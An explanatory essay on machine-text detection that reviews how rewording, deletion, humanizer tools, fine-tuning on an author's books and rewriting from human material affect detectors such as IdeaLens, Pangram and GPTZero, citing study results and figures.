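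A rewrite that changes more of the content doesn't necessarily make machine text look more human, because it may change things that have little to do with whether a machine wrote the text.

### Rewording and reordering

Rewording preserves the signs of both human and machine ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues report that when a model made minor corrections to student essays, IdeaLens flagged 0.5% of them as having machine ideas, while Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% because it analyzes the prose. Editing clichés and purple prose out of machine-written text lowered the score of Russell and colleagues' narrative classifier by less than two points.

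Reordering can hide a template. If a model's restaurant reviews always go from the location to the food, the staff, the menu and the ideal customer, moving the menu to the front makes one review look less like the others. Opening a story at the funeral instead of with the first clue also brings it closer to how people write, though people jump around in time only slightly more than models do. But reordering the Trattoria Lucia review wouldn't add any information about a visit. For web documents in general, order seems to matter little, since IdeaLens did almost as well when its outlines were in random order.

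Reordering a text loses more of its meaning when its parts depend closely on each other. A list of tips loses nothing. In the visitor's review, the waiter takes the coffees off the bill because he forgot the bread, and a rewrite that puts the coffees first makes him look merely generous. Under the strict definition used in the earlier information-theory argument, order is part of the meaning, so no reordered text is a faithful paraphrase, though most people would still call a reshuffled list of tips a faithful paraphrase.

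### Deleting

Deletion can remove a sign that is present in the text. Cutting the promise that Trattoria Lucia "is sure to impress" removes an unsupported claim, and cutting the last paragraph of a story may remove the narrator's explanation of the theme. But deletion can't add a missing detail or a subplot. A summary of the machine-written review, such as "Trattoria Lucia serves classic Italian food in the city centre", is hard to recognise as machine-written only because it is no longer a review.

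Summaries also remove the signs of human origin. Suppose again that 60% of human reviews and 30% of machine reviews mention something that went wrong, and that a summarizer drops the mishap half the time. Then 30% of the human summaries and 15% of the machine summaries mention one. A mishap that survives is still twice as common in human text, so it is as good a sign as before. A missing mishap has become much weaker evidence of a machine:

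$$\frac{70}{40} = 1.75 \quad\text{before,}\qquad \frac{85}{70} \approx 1.21 \quad\text{after}$$

A detector that flags vague texts would be riskier to use on summaries, because the share of human texts without a mishap has risen from 40% to 70%, and all of those texts would look a little more machine-written.

Rewriting for a lay audience also often deletes content, which may be why it lowered the scores most in the five-stage test of research ideas. Such deletion can be appropriate, as in a leaflet for patients, which should leave out most of what a medical paper contains. The leaflet's vagueness is then due more to its audience than to its author.

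### What humanizers damage by accident

Humanizers change facts as well as wording, although in theory they should only reword. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) checked the output of 11 commercial humanizers in the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard. The tools rewrote 33 machine-written texts, including essays, blog posts, business emails and news articles. Twenty of these texts contained at least one item that a program could check: a number or date, the name of a person or organization, or a phrase of at least three words in quotation marks. Depending on the tool, the rewrites changed or dropped at least one such item in 7 to 13 of the 20 texts (35% to 65%). In the September round, which used other texts, the range was 19% to 50%.

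The tools changed quotations most often. Six of the texts contained 15 quoted phrases in total, and no tool kept more than four word for word. But only six of the phrases were statements by named people. Some of the others were sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, which a tool can reword without making anything false. Apart from quotations, the tools changed or dropped at least one number or name in 11% to 58% of the texts, and 4% to 27% of all the numbers and names.

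Two AI systems reviewed the checking program's work and found it fairly accurate, but no person reviewed it. The program misses some errors. For example, one source advised readers to rest 2 to 3 days before an event, and a rewrite told them to "take it easy the day before". The program accepted this because it matched the 2 to "a second ride" elsewhere in the rewrite.

These errors probably do little to hide where the content came from. As with the rewritten football report, a wrong figure is still a specific detail. Dropping the figure makes the text vaguer, which is more typical of machine text. A humanizer would hide machine content better by adding the kinds of detail that people include, but the audit covered only what the tools lost or changed.

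Tools that altered more items tended to fool commercial detectors more often, but the correlation between keeping items and fooling detectors was uncertain enough that there may be no relationship (−0.46, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.08). Undetectable AI altered something in 55% of the texts but fooled the detectors least, with an average "human" score of 13%. UndetectedGPT altered something in 35% and scored 87%. These detectors probably rely mainly on prose, so even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that factual errors hide a machine's ideas.

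Accuracy also depends on the tool and the text. Wang and colleagues tested four versions of an open humanizer with 12 billion parameters on passages from U.S. government agencies. All four kept at least 97% of the numbers and names. But they reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 quotations, most of them statements by named people, although they were prompted to leave quotations unchanged. A humanized news article can therefore have all its figures right and still misquote someone.

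### What one humanizer did to academic abstracts

The leaderboard audit shows what humanizers get wrong, but not how they evade detectors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) measured several features of wording before and after humanizing. They had Gemini 3 Flash write three new versions of each of 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, then ran the new versions and the human originals through Undetectable AI.

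Before this step, Pangram 3.2 caught 81% to 87% of the model's versions, depending on the period the abstracts came from, and GPTZero caught 56% to 62%. Afterwards, neither caught more than about 4%. Yet this humanizer did worst at fooling detectors on the October leaderboard. The companies may have improved their detectors between the two tests, which also used different kinds of text and perhaps different settings. How well a humanizer works evidently depends a lot on when and how someone tests it.

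The wording changed as expected. The average share of words with at least ten characters fell from 18.4% to 13.8%, and the share of words on a standard academic vocabulary list fell from 15.7% to 12.1%. Texts with more of these words had tended to get higher detector scores. The ratio of different words to total words also fell, from 0.70 to about 0.61.

These figures suggest that the humanizer mainly swapped academic words for plainer ones. But the average text also grew from 180 to 229 words, and multiplying the averages gives a different picture:

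| Approximate count per abstract | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words with at least ten characters | 33 | 32 |
| Academic words | 28 | 28 |
| Different words | 126 | 139 |
| All words | 180 | 229 |

These counts are rough because they come from multiplying averages rather than counting words in each text. They suggest that the humanizer kept the number of long and academic words about the same but added about 50 shorter words, which lowered the share of long and academic ones. It may also have replaced some long words with other long words, which these measures can't detect.

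The extra words could be padding, such as "in order to" for "to", or they could add new claims about the research, which would change the content. Karr and colleagues measured only surface features. They found that the vocabulary changed, but they didn't assess whether the scientific meaning stayed the same.

### Adding what a machine text lacks

Missing details are the main sign in the content that rewording, reordering and deleting can't remove. Either a model or a person has to add them. A model can invent a wood stove for Trattoria Lucia, which makes the review look more like a visitor's but also makes it false. A person who has been there can add the toilet door, but then part of the content is human, and a detector of ideas that labels the review human would be partly right, as IdeaLens was with some of the TwiceTold stories it missed.

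Some additions take much less work than others. Russell and colleagues found that the narrator addresses the reader directly in 28% of human stories and 7% of machine ones. A single aside to the reader would add this feature to a machine story. Adding a subplot takes more work because its events must fit the rest of the story, so subplots are probably a more durable sign.

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied how people edit machine-written drafts in practice. The 81 participants worked on texts in which their own style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. They listed some details for each text. For some of the texts, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft of about 150 words, which they edited for at least two minutes. They wrote the others themselves.

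Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, as measured by LUAR, the authorship model that Malik and Awan also used. But the edited drafts were still closer to machine text, and to other people's edited drafts, than to the same person's unaided writing. Participants rated the edited drafts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written alone. The measured gap between a participant's edited and unaided texts may be too large, because the texts were for different tasks, and people may write an apology differently from a wedding speech.

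Participants had to supply only 30 characters of details, or about six words, so the model could invent most of a 150-word draft before they edited it. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, and one edit changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". A faithful paraphraser would not make an edit like this, because it replaces a generic or wrong detail with one the writer chose. However, participants were asked to make up the details for privacy, so they had less to correct than someone writing to a real friend would.

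Other edits show that human changes don't always add human-looking content. One participant cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". This sounds less like a chatbot, but it removes the only specific detail about him, his generosity. Someone else added "She will forever be a part of our lives", which would suit almost any eulogy. A detector that treats such general statements as signs of machine writing would count this sentence as one, even though a person wrote it.

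After the study, 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather edit a draft in future, and 20 said they would rather write alone. Those who preferred to write alone gave more weight to the drafts' lack of originality, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in the weight they gave to style. Baumler and colleagues therefore suggest that better ideas in the first draft may help people more than a better imitation of their style.

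### Training a model on an author's books

Fine-tuning changes the model instead of rewriting its output, and it can affect prose detectors much more. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduate students from leading creative writing programmes and several chatbots write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors.

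Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from chatbots given only a prompt with samples of the author's work, but just 3% of those from the specially trained models. GPTZero flagged 91% and 0%. Readers with creative writing training strongly preferred the human passages to the prompted ones, but they chose the trained models' passages for quality in an estimated 58% of comparisons with human ones.

Each trained model wrote only one passage for the comparison, so 3% apparently means one passage out of 30. With so few passages, the underlying rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, which is still far below 97%.

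The study doesn't test whether training removes signs of machine ideas. The writers, the prompted chatbots and the trained models all received a detailed description of what happens in a passage by the real author. Most of the content was therefore human in both machine conditions, so the fall from 97% to 3% must come mainly from the prose. The researchers' analysis of what had changed also concerned style. Before the models were trained, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' preferences, compared with about 1% afterwards, which isn't distinguishable from zero.

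Training of this kind might reach some of the content. A description of a passage leaves out many small details, so the model has to supply them, and its training examples show which details the author chose. The model could learn to put the blocked battery hatch in a camera review instead of "premium audio fidelity", or it could learn only the rhythm and vocabulary. To find out, researchers would have to give the trained models a one-line prompt, let them work out the whole story, and run a detector of ideas or plots on the result.

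The method also needs a large body of one person's writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training on an author's copyrighted books to imitate that author shouldn't count as fair use under U.S. law, because readers may buy the imitation instead.

### Starting again from human material

A model can also write from material in which a person has already worked out the ideas. Detectors of machine ideas then have little to find, but for a different reason than when someone disguises a machine's ideas. The three versions of each abstract in Karr and colleagues' study show how prose detectors handle such texts. These are the percentages they flagged for abstracts first published between 2013 and 2015, before chatbots could have influenced the originals:

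| What Gemini received and did | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract, to improve | 64.4 | 37.6 |
| The abstract and the article, to improve | 80.1 | 45.4 |
| The article, to write a new abstract | 97.4 | 84.3 |

Neither detector flagged any of the originals. Humans did the research behind all three versions, and the flags increased as the model did more of the writing. In a new abstract, the model does decide some of the content, such as which findings to mention. But when Rajendhran and colleagues tested abstracts from this collection that a model had generated from a human abstract, IdeaLens flagged 8.2% and Pangram 4 flagged 96.4%.

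Wang and colleagues' government passages also had human content throughout. Models rewrote 92 passages in an exaggerated chatbot style with instructions to keep every fact, and the open humanizer then rewrote the results. Since all the versions covered the same facts, a detector had to rely on the prose or on framing sentences the models added. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did little better than guessing at telling the chatbot-style versions from the originals, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57. On the 38 newest passages they scored 0.37 and 0.39, so they usually rated the machine's version as more human than the original. This fits Perrone and Romano's finding that both detectors often miss machine prose when the content came from a person.

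Developers of language models make synthetic training text from the same two sources of content. A model can rephrase human web pages, or it can write new documents about a given topic. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini and colleagues (2024) had a model reword web pages in styles such as Wikipedia's. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared rephrased pages with model-generated textbook-style text. Training on the generated textbooks alone left models worse at predicting many kinds of text. A narrower range of ideas or of styles could explain this.

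If IdeaShift's results carry over, a detector of ideas would flag most of the generated text and little of the rephrased text. A developer could use it to exclude machine ideas from a training set and still keep most rephrased pages, while a filter based on prose would discard many of them.

It is less clear whether a language model would recognize a reworded synthetic document without being trained to do so. The developers of IdeaLens trained it for this task, so its results don't answer the question. Wang and colleagues provide closer evidence from Jev, a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. They asked it who had produced each government passage, without training it on examples. Jev distinguished the originals from the chatbot-style versions with an AUROC of 0.943 and from the humanized versions with an AUROC of 0.864, so rewording made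 recognition harder but didn't prevent it. Jev also rated 24% of the human originals as more likely to be machine-written than human-written.

The facts in that test came from humans, so Jev's success doesn't show that it can recognize machine ideas. The leaderboard texts had machine content, and Jev's average probability that they were machine-made was 93% before humanizing and 88% afterwards. The average was still 86% for the tool that best fooled the commercial detectors. Jev may have recognized the content, or it may have detected traces of machine style that the other detectors missed. The leaderboard had no human texts of the same kinds, so Jev might also give high probabilities to any blog post or cover letter.
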